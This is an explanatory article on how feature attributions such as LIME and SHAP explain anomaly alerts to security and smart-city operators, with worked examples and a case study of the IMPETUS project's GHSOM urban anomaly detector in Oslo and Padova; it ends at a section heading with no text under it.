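# Explaining AI Alerts to Operators in Security and Smart-City Monitoring

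## Alerts, anomaly scores and what an explanation can answer

Automated monitoring systems watch computer networks, water and power plants, streets and crowds. They turn streams of measurements into alerts, which are messages that something may need a person's attention. An operator (in computer security, more often called an analyst) has to decide whether anything is wrong and what to do about it. Many of these systems rely on machine-learning models that people cannot interpret directly, so vendors and researchers often attach an explanation to the alert. The explanation is usually a ranked list of the measurements that raised the model's output. The research field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

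In a large organisation, the operators who monitor for threats work in a security operations centre, a term that covers both the team and the room. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual division of labour. Junior analysts do triage, deciding quickly which alerts are real and which to pursue first. More senior analysts investigate the alerts that juniors escalate, and a third group does forensics and hunts for threats that raised no alert.

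### From a measurement to a decision

Much of this monitoring depends on anomaly detectors, models that learn what normal data look like and flag data that differ. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) describes a neural network trained only on records of normal plant operation, because abnormal operation is hard to define in advance. The network predicts the next sensor values from the ones just observed, and the system uses the gap between the predicted and measured values to decide whether to raise an alarm.

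In an invented example, the network uses the last ten minutes of data to predict that the water level in a tank will be 62 cm, but the sensor reads 71 cm. Dividing the 9 cm gap by the network's usual error for this sensor, 1.5 cm, gives an anomaly score of 6. The engineers who installed the system set the threshold at 4, so this score triggers an alert. The operator sees a time, a score and perhaps a list with the level sensor at the top. The same score could result from a failing sensor, a stuck valve, an attacker feeding in false readings, or a maintenance crew topping up the tank with a hose. So the operator checks a second gauge and calls the crew, then either closes the alert or stops the pump.

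People choose the threshold, and the 2019 paper reports setting some of its parameters by rule of thumb. One false alarm in its tests began at 19:18:41 on 29 December 2015 and lasted three and a half minutes. It involved two tags (the labels plant engineers give their devices), P-201 and P-205, and no attack was under way. Other false alarms for the same part of the plant coincided with an attack on a different part.

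### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other events, producing 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. An operator who opens an alert at random has just under a 1% chance of finding an attack, and reviewing all 10,098 alerts at two minutes each takes about 337 hours.

Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because catching every attack would add only one true alert. The false-alarm rate matters much more, and it would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.01%, before half of the alerts were real. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they hear "99% accurate" and conclude that an alert is 99% likely to be real. Ndichu and colleagues credit the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson with working out what this fallacy means for intrusion detection. Two decades later, they regard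 it as a main cause of alert fatigue, in which analysts see so many false alerts that they start to miss the real ones.

Real figures are similar to the invented ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the nine-member security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, covering April 2018 to July 2022. The team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were connected with a successful attack. NCSA is a research site with an unusually open network, so the exact share will not apply to a bank, but successful attacks are probably a small enough share of alerts to cause difficulty at almost any site. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, counted 15,060 alerts in one week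 at one company, from six rules in just one of its several tools.

In the arithmetic above, a false alert is a mistake by the detector. Yang and colleagues found that 49% of the NCSA alerts were instead benign triggers, where the rule matched exactly what it was written to match but the event had a legitimate reason. At least another 27% were real attacks that failed. A perfect explanation of why the system raised a benign trigger would show no detector error, and the analyst would still have nothing to investigate.

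One remedy is to rank alerts instead of cutting them off at a threshold, so that analysts work down from the top until their time runs out. Uetz and colleagues tested simple ranking methods on eight sets of alerts. On average, a true alert had a 92% chance of ranking above a false one, compared with 72% when they ranked by the severity label attached to each detection rule. Ranking only changes the order of the work, so someone still has to decide about each alert that reaches the top.

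### Three questions about one alert

An operator may want to know why the model flagged an observation, what happened in the world, or why a particular response is justified. People often confuse these three questions, and the answer to any of them can be called an "explanation".

Yang and colleagues reconstruct a break-in at NCSA from the alerts and the incident report. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured Postgres database, and two minutes later downloaded three files to it. The attacker then used the server to scan at least 250 outside machines and attempt 1,069 web logins. The monitoring tool raised 1,069 alerts for the login attempts, one for the scan, and about 30 more for invalid certificates, password guessing and further scanning. Analysts cut the server off, confirmed that the download was malicious, suspended related servers and blocked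 access to Postgres.

The tool flagged the server because it repeatedly tried to log in to other machines, which a rule covers. That explanation of the alert is true and complete, even though it doesn't mention the database. But the database was the way in, so it is part of the root cause, the event in the world that produced the unusual data. Knowing the root cause does not settle whether the analysts were right to suspend the related servers as well. That depends on how much disruption the suspension caused, how sure the analysts were, what milder steps they had and who had the authority. Legal duties to give reasons concern whether the suspension was justified.

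A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced afterward by a separate method. The method uses the model, the flagged observation and usually some reference data. It has no other information about the tank or server being monitored, so it can explain only why the model flagged the observation. The standard for judging the explanation is faithfulness, or how well it matches what the model computed. A faithful explanation gives the operator a place to start investigating, but the operator still has to follow it up with evidence from elsewhere.

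### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution is the most used type of explanation for anomaly detectors, according to a review of attribution methods by Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*. It gives each input (or feature) a number that measures how much it contributed to the model's output. Sorting the inputs by that number gives a feature ranking. An attribution is local when it concerns one output, such as an alert at 19:18, and global when it describes the model's behaviour over a whole population of cases. Operators mostly see local attributions.

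A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have flipped the output, such as that there would have been no alert if the level had read 67 cm. Logic-based methods look for a smallest set of readings that guarantees the model's verdict whatever the other readings are. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, ran one such method and SHAP, the most widely used attribution method, on the same alerts from three 5G datasets. The two methods selected markedly different features, although the logic-based method missed none of SHAP's top-ranked ones. Both results can be correct, because SHAP estimates how much each reading added to the model's output, while the logic-based method identifies readings that are enough to guarantee the verdict. An operator who sees only a list of features cannot tell which of these it shows.

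Some models are interpretable by design and need no separate explanation method. Examples include short decision trees and the risk-based alerting that Uetz and colleagues evaluated. A crashing PDF reader, a newly created user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be too trivial to review, but a rule can add up their points when all three occur on one machine within a day. The sum is itself the explanation, so its faithfulness is not in doubt. It still doesn't show whether the machine has malware or a new employee opened a faulty PDF.

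### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one output of a complicated model by fitting a simple model around it. LIME generates thousands of variants of the case by switching off random parts, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear formula with only a few features to the results, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original case. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. The formula has to match the model only near this one case, which Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity. They also note that software can measure the match on the same variants and show it to the user. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear formula will fit well, and users can't tell this from the coefficients alone.

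LIME's best-known example is a program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. This is a shortcut, an accidental pattern in the training data that a model uses in place of the thing it should detect. The explanation was useful because it faithfully showed how a bad model worked, and because any reader knows that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. An operator looking at 50 sensor tags may not know which ones are irrelevant.

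### Shapley values, worked for two features

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its players according to what each adds. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the rise in the model's score. For feature i among n features the formula is

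φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is a weight, and the second is the change in the score when i is added to S. The weights make the result the average of this change over all the orders in which the features could be added.

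Two features, A and B, can be added in two orders. Suppose the anomaly score is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

- A adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 when it joins first and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 when it joins second. The average is 0.45.
- B adds 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 when it joins first and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 when it joins second. The average is 0.35.

The two values sum to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. This property, called completeness, is much of the method's appeal. The computation grows quickly because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, so 50 sensors have more than a thousand trillion. In practice, SHAP software estimates the values from a sample of subsets, and one popular version does so by running LIME's procedure with particular weights.

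The values for A and B don't show how much of the score comes from their combination. A alone adds 0.2 and B alone adds 0.1, so most of the 0.8 comes from the two together, and the formula splits that part evenly. A second model with scores of 0.1, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.9 in the same four situations also gives A 0.45 and B 0.35, so the operator sees identical bars. With an alert threshold of 0.5, bringing either reading back to normal clears the first model's alert, but bringing B back to normal in the second model leaves the score at 0.55 and the alert stands.

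*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP is. A linear method gives each feature the value it would get on its own when features do not interact. For reasonably rich models, including neural networks, someone who relies on these attributions alone can, in the worst case, do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds when a feature changes. Raising a reading that has a positive value might not raise the score, and a reading with a value of zero might still affect it. SHAP attributions are informative for a linear model, but an operator rarely knows how close to linear the model is.

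### The baseline behind "neither"

The score of 0.1 "with neither" depends on the choice of baseline. A model built for two inputs cannot run on none, so the software replaces each missing feature with a baseline value, which may be zero, an average over past data, or values from similar cases. Suppose A is the power draw of a pump, B is the level in the tank it fills, and the 0.1 came from using year-round averages for both. If A's baseline is instead its usual value at this hour, when the pump always runs, the actual reading of A no longer differs from the baseline, and adding or removing A changes nothing. The score with neither feature becomes 0.3 and the score with B alone becomes 0.9, so A gets 0 and B gets 0.6. A has moved from the top of the list to the bottom, although the model, the observation and the alert are unchanged.

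Both results are correct, since one explains what is unusual compared with the year and the other what is unusual compared with this time of day. A baseline of zero can be worse than either, because zero often has an arbitrary meaning. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates this with a model that uses a person's height and weight. Lundberg and Lee had justified their method with a proof that only one way of dividing the score has certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, replied that people compute Shapley values in many ways which "give very different results", so the proof does little to settle how the score should be divided. Some of those ways give credit to features that the model never uses.

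Tritscher and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline affects SHAP, using 86 fraud cases from the accounts of a simulated company. Auditing experts had marked the entries that pointed to fraud, and the score measured how well SHAP ranked those entries above the rest, with 100 being perfect. SHAP scored 74.4 with averages as the baseline, 82.1 with zeros, and 56.0 with the most similar normal records. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) proposes a procedure that computes a new baseline for each case and each set of features, and this scored highest, at 88.6. On photographs of faulty wire mesh, however, the same procedure scored 57.7, the lowest of the four.

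The poor results for similar records conflict with the advice in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025), which recommends choosing the baseline from data points that resemble the anomaly to keep the context intact. The two works used different data and picked their neighbours differently, so the results don't refute that advice. Still, "the system provides SHAP explanations" is an incomplete description of a product, and a buyer should ask which baseline it uses.

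### An anomaly has no class of its own

Part of the trouble is that these methods were not made for anomaly detection. A program that recognises dogs has learned a labelled class, "dog", and an explanation can show which parts of a picture count as evidence for it. Painting the average colour over the dog removes that evidence. An anomaly detector has learned only what is normal. Everything else is anomalous, so there is no labelled class whose evidence one could add or remove. Tritscher and colleagues demonstrate this on a photograph of wire mesh with one bent wire. Painting over the bent part removes the fault but leaves a blotch, which is also abnormal. The score may therefore stay high, and the method may then attribute little of it to the bent wire. The same problem occurs in plant data, where combining an average flow reading with a closed valve creates a state that the plant never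 produces.

Another mismatch arises when the monitor forecasts one quantity from others. In the building-energy example in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023), a model f forecasts consumption from inputs x such as outside temperature and humidity, and an anomaly is a large gap between the forecast f(x) and the meter reading y. Idé and Abe proved that LIME and Shapley values are "deviation-agnostic" in this setting, meaning that they account for the forecast and ignore the gap. Applying them to f(x) − y does not help, because y stays fixed while the method varies the inputs, so it cancels out. The operator would get the same list even if the meter had matched the forecast exactly. The proof is limited to explanations of such forecasts. Shapley values computed on a score that includes the size of the gap, such as the squared error, do not have this defect. Idé and Abe instead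 look for the correction to each input that would make the meter reading most probable, which is similar to a counterfactual.

A correct attribution of the anomaly score can still mislead operators about what is actually wrong. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) simulated two sensors whose readings normally move together and disturbed only the second. The test flagged a sensor as anomalous when its Shapley value passed a threshold. In some simulated cases, the probability that the test also flagged the healthy sensor approached one as the disturbance grew.

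This happens because the formula gives a high score to improbable combinations of readings. A normal reading paired with a highly abnormal one is improbable, so part of the score is attributed to the healthy sensor, and that amount grows with the disturbance. If the normal correlation is 0.9 and the healthy sensor reads exactly its average, it receives about 40% of the total. The disturbed sensor still ranks higher in this simple case, so an operator who reads only the top line would see the right one. The 40% correctly describes the score, even though the healthy sensor is not faulty. A test that scored each sensor separately needed much less computation and kept the risk of wrongly flagging the healthy one reasonably small at every size of disturbance.

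### Having an explanation and understanding the system

The usual reason for giving operators explanations is to help them understand the system. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose treating understanding as a set of abilities that researchers can test. The least demanding is recognising, such as knowing that the bar marked P-201 refers to a device. The more demanding ones are assessing whether an output is reasonable, predicting what the system will do, intervening to get a different result, explaining the system to others, and designing one. Many people shown a SHAP chart can recognise what its bars refer to but can do none of the rest.

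Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, draw a simpler distinction between comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. They warn that an explanation can leave a false impression of understanding. Speith and colleagues cite supporting evidence from 2002 experiments, in which people consistently overrated how well they understood everyday objects. In a control room, this false impression could contribute to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

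Which abilities understanding requires is debatable. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts the abilities view as a requirement for software that explains itself, and counts people as understanding something if they have "one or several" of the relevant abilities. That standard is too lenient for operators, because someone who could only read the labels would meet it. To handle an alert, an operator needs at least to be able to predict how the system would respond if a reading changed, check its output against independent evidence, and act on the result.

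The prediction, at least, does not need an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues found that running the model again with changed inputs can beat many elaborate methods, once it is clear what the user wants to know. For the pump and the tank, with the original baseline, this takes two runs. Setting the power draw to normal lowers the score to 0.2, and setting the level to normal lowers it to 0.3. Either change clears the alert, which the operator could not have learned from the attributions of 0.45 and 0.35. The operator still has to check the second gauge to find out whether the tank is really overfull.

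## Oslo's urban anomaly detector and its feature rankings

IMPETUS (Intelligent Management of Processes, Ethics and Technology for Urban Safety) was a European Union research project on security in public spaces. It had 17 partners and held live exercises in Oslo and Padova, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results. One of its tools, the Urban Anomaly Detector, monitors data from a city's sensors and alerts operators in the security operations centre when the data depart from the norm. Researchers at the University of Bari developed the detection method. *Distributed and explainable GHSOM for anomaly detection in sensor networks* (Mignone, Corizzo and Ceci, 2024) gives the fullest account of it.

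Each alert can come with a feature ranking. The software takes this ranking from the same calculation that triggers the alert, so it doesn't need a separate explanation method such as SHAP. There is therefore little doubt that the ranking is faithful, which makes the detector a good case for studying how much a faithful ranking helps an operator.

### How the detector learns what is normal

The detector stores a set of prototypes. A prototype is a list of numbers with the same entries as a sensor record, and it stands for a group of similar records, such as weekday mornings at one crossing. The prototypes form a grid, which gives the method its name, the self-organising map. The Bari team used a "growing hierarchical" version (GHSOM), which adds prototypes and further grids where the data need them. Training works as follows:

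1. The software averages all the training records and measures how widely they scatter around that average.
2. It creates a grid of two by two prototypes with random values.
3. It finds the nearest prototype to each training record and moves that prototype towards the record. Neighbouring prototypes on the grid move too, but less the further away they are. The software repeats this many times while shrinking the neighbourhood.
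4. If the prototypes are still too far from their records on average, it finds the worst-fitting one and inserts a new row or column between it and its least similar neighbour. Then it trains the enlarged grid again.
5. Once the grid fits, the software checks each prototype separately. A prototype whose records still scatter too widely gets a new grid of its own, one level down, and the procedure repeats there.

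The hierarchy is useful because a city has several normal patterns. Traffic may almost vanish at night and peak around noon, so a single average would describe neither period.

After training, the software compares each new record with its nearest prototype and raises an alert if

distance > m + t × σ

Here m is an average distance computed from the training data, σ is the standard deviation of the distances between training records and prototypes, and t controls the sensitivity. Few people could say whether t should be 3 or 12, so the software sets it from a number operators can understand, the percentage of training records that may trigger an alert. It widens the threshold until only that percentage of records lies outside. Because the training data have no labels, every record outside the threshold counts as a false alarm.

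With a tolerance of zero, the detector's threshold must be wide enough to accept all the training data, which may include a car accident or roadworks. It will then accept later accidents too. On traffic data from an Italian city, Mignone and colleagues got the best results with a tolerance of 0.02%, and at zero the detector treated everything as normal. The data held 370,775 records from 93 sensors over about 15 days, so 0.02% is about 74 false alarms, or five a day. The 2% they chose for a set of wind farms would have meant about 500 a day.

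The threshold is equally wide around every prototype, which may be a weakness. Counts vary much less at night than during the day, so daytime variation can widen the threshold enough that the detector misses an unusual reading at 3 a.m. Once the traffic detector had enough training data to become stable, its three worst results all came between 7 and 11 p.m. The researchers attributed this to the small number of vehicles at night, but the shared threshold could also have contributed.

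### From a distance to a ranking

The ranking divides the squared distance among the features. For a record x and its nearest prototype w, the share of feature i is

share(i) = (xᵢ − wᵢ)² / Σₖ (xₖ − wₖ)²

The sum runs over all the features, so the shares add up to 1. The software first scales the features to comparable ranges, because otherwise a change of unit would change the ranking.

In an invented example, an air-quality station measures nitric oxide (NO), nitrogen dioxide (NO2), the total of the two (NOx), and PM10, which is particulate matter up to 10 micrometres across. After scaling, a record differs from its nearest prototype by 0.3 for NO, 0.2 for NO2, 0.3 for NOx and 0.1 for PM10. The squares of these differences are 0.09, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.23. The distance is the square root of that sum, 0.48, which exceeds the threshold of 0.40, so the station raises an alert.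 NO and NOx each contribute 39% of the sum, NO2 contributes 17% and PM10 contributes 4%.

If every difference is half as large, the distance drops to 0.24 and there is no alert, but the shares stay the same. The shares show which features contribute to the departure from normal, but not how large it is. Squaring also removes the sign, so an NO reading 0.3 below the prototype gets the same 39% as one 0.3 above it. The operator cannot tell from the ranking whether the air is unusually dirty or clean. Similarly, a crowd sensor can produce the same ranking for a packed square and a deserted one.

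Showing the distance, the threshold and the prototype's values next to the measured ones would easily close both gaps. The operator could then also work out which reading would clear the alert. Returning NO to the prototype's value removes 39% of the squared distance and leaves a distance of 0.37, which is below the threshold. Doing the same for NO2 leaves 0.44, and for PM10 it leaves 0.47, so the alert stands in both cases. Each feature's contribution can be subtracted separately because the squared distance is a sum with no interaction between features. Another prototype might be nearer after the change, but that could only shorten the distance further. The output Mignone and colleagues describe, a yes or no plus the ranking, isn't enough for this calculation.

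They nevertheless conclude that the explanations highlight how severe an anomaly is, based on daily pollen and weather records for Padova from 2014 to 2019. They took official tables that class concentrations from weak to very strong, converted the classes into weights between 0 and 1, and added up the weights of the top-ranked features. The highest total was 8.01 out of a possible 10, for 4 April 2014, and the regional environment agency's charts show high concentrations of several pollens around that date. But the severity comes from the official tables. The ranking only determines which features enter the sum and in what order, and that order didn't match the weights. Willow pollen, with a weight of 0.67, ranked above cypress and yew pollen, with 1.00. A city that wants its alerts to show severity needs such tables for its own sensors, and no published table exists for the number of people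 in a square.

### Measurements that count twice

In the invented example, NOx is the sum of NO and NO2, so the same gases are counted twice. If an engineer deletes the NOx column, the shares become 64% for NO, 29% for NO2 and 7% for PM10. NO moves from a tie for first place to a clear lead, even though the air is the same.

The deletion also shortens the distance from 0.48 to 0.37, which would cancel the alert if the threshold stayed at 0.40. In practice the engineer would retrain the detector, which would also change the threshold. The duplicate column still makes the detector more sensitive to nitrogen oxides than to other pollutants, an effect that whoever chose the columns probably didn't intend. If NO, NO2 and NOx are each 0.25 from the prototype and everything else is normal, the distance is 0.43, which triggers an alert. A pollutant with only one column would have to be more than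 0.40 away to trigger one by itself.

Particle measurements overlap in the same way, since PM10 includes the finer PM2.5, which includes the still finer PM1. An operator is better off reading related features as a group. In the example, nitrogen oxides account for 96% of the squared distance and particles for 4%. Without the NOx column, the nitrogen group accounts for 93%, so group totals are steadier than individual shares, although the extra sensitivity remains.

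### Oslo's air in October 2021

The Bari researchers first tried the method on real air-quality data from Oslo. In the 2022 conference paper *Anomaly Detection for Physical Threat Intelligence*, Mignone, Malerba and Ceci trained it on hourly data from January to September 2021 and ran it on October's readings. The data came from three stations. Hjortnes measured NO, NO2, NOx, PM10 and PM2.5, and Loallmenningen measured these plus PM1. Spikersuppa measured only PM10 and PM2.5, and the detector raised no alerts there.

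At Hjortnes, NO, NO2 and NOx were the three top-ranked features whenever the detector raised an alert. This fits the peaks in the station's graphs, but these three of the station's five data columns describe the same two gases, so they will tend to move up the ranking together.

The most instructive case is one in which the detector raised no alert. At 10 a.m. on 21 October, the PM1 concentration was very high and PM1 ranked first, yet the record stayed below the threshold. Mignone and colleagues explain that the detector considers several pollutants together, and a sudden rise in one of them is sometimes not enough. (They discuss the case alongside a graph for Hjortnes, which had no PM1 sensor, so the reading presumably came from Loallmenningen.)

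Whether this was a miss depends on what the city wants to know. The detector worked as designed, because the record as a whole was not unusual enough to trigger an alert. Someone watching for smoke from a fire would probably have wanted one, and a separate limit on each pollutant would have provided it. The sensor may also have been failing, since PM10 includes PM1 and a really large rise in PM1 should show up in both. Or the rise may have been large for PM1 but small relative to PM10. The ranking does not show which explanation is right, and an operator who receives rankings only with alerts would never have seen this one.

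The pollutant that contributes most to a distance is not necessarily the one that pushed it over the threshold. PM1 at Loallmenningen was about as high at 9 p.m. on 26 October as at 4 p.m. on 27 October, but only the second reading triggered an alert. The difference was that the other pollutants rose sharply on the 27th. PM1 was generally the most decisive pollutant at this station. If it also ranked first on the 27th, an operator would naturally have concluded that PM1 caused the alert, even though a similar amount had caused none the evening before.

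These results have no score because nobody had labelled the October data. The researchers marked the alerts on graphs of the pollutants and judged by eye whether they coincided with peaks. This shows that the detector responds to high readings, as expected from a method that measures distance, but not that anything happened in Oslo at those hours that an operator should have acted on.

### Buses and cars with inserted anomalies

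In the same paper, the researchers tested the detector on a week of position data from Oslo's buses. They divided the city into 100 areas and computed features such as each area's average delay in every five-minute interval. They had no data on real incidents, so they simulated them. They chose 10% of the hourly test windows and, in each record of those windows, overwrote three randomly chosen columns with random values.

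The detector caught 85.74% of the altered records, and 99.77% of its alerts were correct. Overall accuracy was 91.33%. Together, these figures imply that about 60% of the scored records were altered, a far higher share of anomalies than operators would see in a control room. The detector wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the normal records. If one record in a thousand were anomalous, the same error rates would make only about 22% of the alerts correct. Real incidents may also be harder to detect than the random values used in the test, which would lower that share further. A bus stuck behind a demonstration has a plausible delay that is consistent with the rest of its record, while random values in three columns may describe an impossible situation.

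The test offered an unusual chance to check whether the explanation points to the right feature, because the researchers knew which three columns they had altered in each record. They could easily have counted how often those columns ranked highest, but the paper reports only how well the detector found the anomalies.

Mignone, Corizzo and Ceci also inserted anomalies into the Italian traffic data, which came from sensors on every road into the city centre in November 2021. To simulate cars entering the centre with no way out, they selected 36 one-hour windows and added random numbers between 0 and 100 to the counts of approaching vehicles and of vehicles whose direction was unknown. However, they left the counts of departing vehicles unchanged, so the test actually simulates a surge of arrivals while cars still leave at the usual rate.

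On this test the detector had a macro F1-score of 0.72. The F1-score combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, and the macro version averages the scores for anomalous and normal records. Perfect detection gives 1, and a detector that never raises an alert gets just under 0.50 at best. The Bari detector beat the four other methods that were not neural networks, which scored between 0.42 and 0.56. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it, scored 1.00.

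### The autoencoder can produce the same ranking

The researchers attribute the autoencoder's perfect score to the way they inserted the anomalies, which happened to suit its alert rule. This is plausible, since their own detector outperformed the autoencoder on the other four datasets. They also argue that the autoencoder, however accurate, offers no explanations.

The second argument is weak. An autoencoder raises an alert when its reconstruction differs too much from the record. That difference comes from the individual features, just as the distance to a prototype does. Anyone can square the error for each feature, divide by the sum of the squares and sort the results. The ranking formula stays the same, except that w becomes the reconstructed record. Mignone and colleagues note that both methods rely on a simple error measure, but in their experiment they ranked the errors of only one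 of the two detectors.

Prototypes may still have an advantage. A prototype exists before the alert, so an operator could check whether it plausibly describes a normal Tuesday morning. An autoencoder computes a new reconstruction for each record, and one bad reading can distort the reconstruction of other features, so the ranking partly attributes the anomaly to them. A prototype can mislead too, because it averages many records and may not match any actual moment. Finding out which ranking is better would require running both on anomalies with a known cause. The traffic data would have allowed this, because the altered columns are known.

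### Constitution Day

Only one of the urban tests used real, labelled anomalies. Its data were pedestrian counts from two points in Oslo, about 70 metres apart, in April and May of 2019 to 2022. The number of people rises abruptly on 17 May, Norway's Constitution Day, so the researchers labelled every record from that date as anomalous and all others as normal. The anomalous label therefore covers four in the morning as well as the celebrations. Two of the four Constitution Days also fell in the pandemic years 2020 and 2021.

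The detector's macro F1-score of 0.60 was the best of the six methods, ahead of the autoencoder's 0.53, but it is not far above what a detector that never raised an alert could score. The loose labels probably explain part of the low score, since no method could recognize a national holiday from the head count on an empty street before dawn.

The crowds were real, but they were not a threat. The city knows the date of the parade, so an alert at noon on 17 May would be what the previous section called a benign trigger. The project planned the Oslo trial for the parade because large crowds can be prime targets for terrorists, according to *Horizon 2020 Project IMPETUS*, a press release from project partner XM Cyber. To help protect those crowds, a detector would have to pick out something unusual within the celebration, but the test measured whether it detected the celebration itself.

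The ranking covers only ten features per record: the number of people, two coordinates, and seven entries for the date and time. If the number of people ranks first, the operator learns that the count was unusual, which an alert from a pedestrian counter already implies. The ranking doesn't show whether the count was too high or too low.

The ranking can be confusing when a time feature comes first. In an invented example with features scaled from 0 to 1, a sensor counts a large crowd, 0.8 on the scale, at 4 a.m. One prototype describes normal nights, with a head count of 0.05, and another describes normal afternoons around 4 p.m., with a head count of 0.8. The record differs from the night prototype by 0.75 in head count and from the afternoon prototype by 0.5 in hour, because twelve hours are half of the scale. The afternoon prototype is nearer, so the hour accounts for 100% of the distance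 and the head count for none. An operator who reads "Hour: 100%" might suspect a broken clock, although "too many people for this hour" and "the wrong hour for this many people" describe the same event. The detector gives the second description because of how the features were scaled.

Showing the prototype would help in this case too. An operator can use a sentence such as "A crowd of this size is normal at 4 p.m., and it is now 4 a.m." Giving the detector more information about the surroundings would also help. In *Towards Explainable Anomaly Detection in Shared Mobility Systems*, Isgandarov, Cederle and colleagues (2025) combine bike-sharing trip records with data on the weather and the availability of public transport, and compute which features matter for the anomalies they find. A ranking based on such data could at least point an operator to a rainstorm or a missing tram service as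 a possible cause. If the detector has only a head count and the time, the operator needs a camera or a police officer on the spot to find the cause.

### What operators received

IMPETUS held three increasingly realistic rounds of exercises in Oslo and Padova, all based on the same scenario of a terrorist attack during a protest. The City of Oslo's *IMPETUS* page reports that more than 200 people took part in a live exercise at City Hall while almost 100 others watched from the roof. According to IMPETUS's *Privacy Impact Assessments and Ethical Analysis*, the detector received public data on bus positions in Oslo, and counts of pedestrians and vehicles entering and leaving an area of the centre in Padova. In Oslo, the detector could therefore pick up an attack on the crowd only through its effect on the buses, and a ranking could only have listed features of bus traffic.

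The same document asserts that because the tool ranks features, the operator can understand how the algorithm produced its output. It gives no evidence for this. A few paragraphs later it recommends training users to understand and evaluate the results, which suggests that the ranking alone isn't enough. The examples above support the recommendation. An operator would have to learn that the shares don't show size or direction, that related columns inflate one another, and that an hour at the top of the list may mean a crowd.

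There is no sign that anyone tested the rankings with operators. Both papers on the method evaluate detection and, in a few cases, compare a ranking with a graph. Among the project publications listed in CORDIS's *Intelligent Management of Processes, Ethics and Technology for Urban Safety*, the operator studies concern a different tool, which monitors operators' mental workload. Tolhuisen, Hrynkiewicz and colleagues evaluated that tool in working security operations centres, so the project had access to suitable participants. End users also gave feedback during the exercises, and some of them may have commented on the detector, but such comments would be weaker evidence than a comparison of decisions made with and without the ranking.

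The latest version of the project's guides for practitioners (IMPETUS, March 2023) covers operators' work in more detail than the technical papers do. *Impact on Basic Security Operations Center (SOC) Processes* describes a cycle of collecting information, analysing it, responding and following up. It places the anomaly detector in the first stage, as a source of early warnings. For the analysis stage, its examples are two other tools, which filter social media posts and reports of cyber threats. Operators are therefore mostly left to work out for themselves what an urban anomaly means. According to the guide, incorrect information at the first stage carries through to every later one.

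To help with the analysis, the project had planned an event classifier, described in the ethics document, that would name the type of threat behind an anomaly. This would come closer to answering the operator's question than a list of features. But a classifier has to learn from labelled examples, and the Bari team had chosen a method that doesn't need labels because labelled anomalies are scarce.

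IMPETUS's *Transformative Effects on Basic SOC Processes* suggests that operators could also use the detector in the follow-up stage, to track the consequences of a response. A response can change a situation without resolving it, for instance when police disperse a disorderly group and it gathers again elsewhere. To track such changes, operators would need to see the distance itself as well as the feature ranking. If the crowd shrinks and every difference from normal halves, each feature's share of the distance stays the same, so the ranking does not change.

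Feature rankings also give operators more to read. IMPETUS's *Potential Operator Overloads* warns that the extra information from the project's tools could overwhelm operators, who may have other sources to monitor at the same time. It advises cities to decide how many tools one person should handle and who has the authority to combine the tools' outputs and make decisions. It also calls for training on the technology's limitations and for human checks before anyone acts on an AI system's output. IMPETUS's *Gains and Brittleness in Joint Attention, Awareness and Sensemaking* adds that different operators may perceive and understand the same data differently. For example, if a ranking lists "People" first, one operator may think of a crowd and another of a faulty counter.

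This advice is sensible, but it rests on general knowledge of control rooms and on the project's own exercises. The guides include a section for the experiences of cities and other organisations that adopt such tools, but no accounts had arrived by 23 December 2022, when the introduction to IMPETUS's *Experiences* (2022) was written.

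## Water and power plants: does the explanation name the right sensor?

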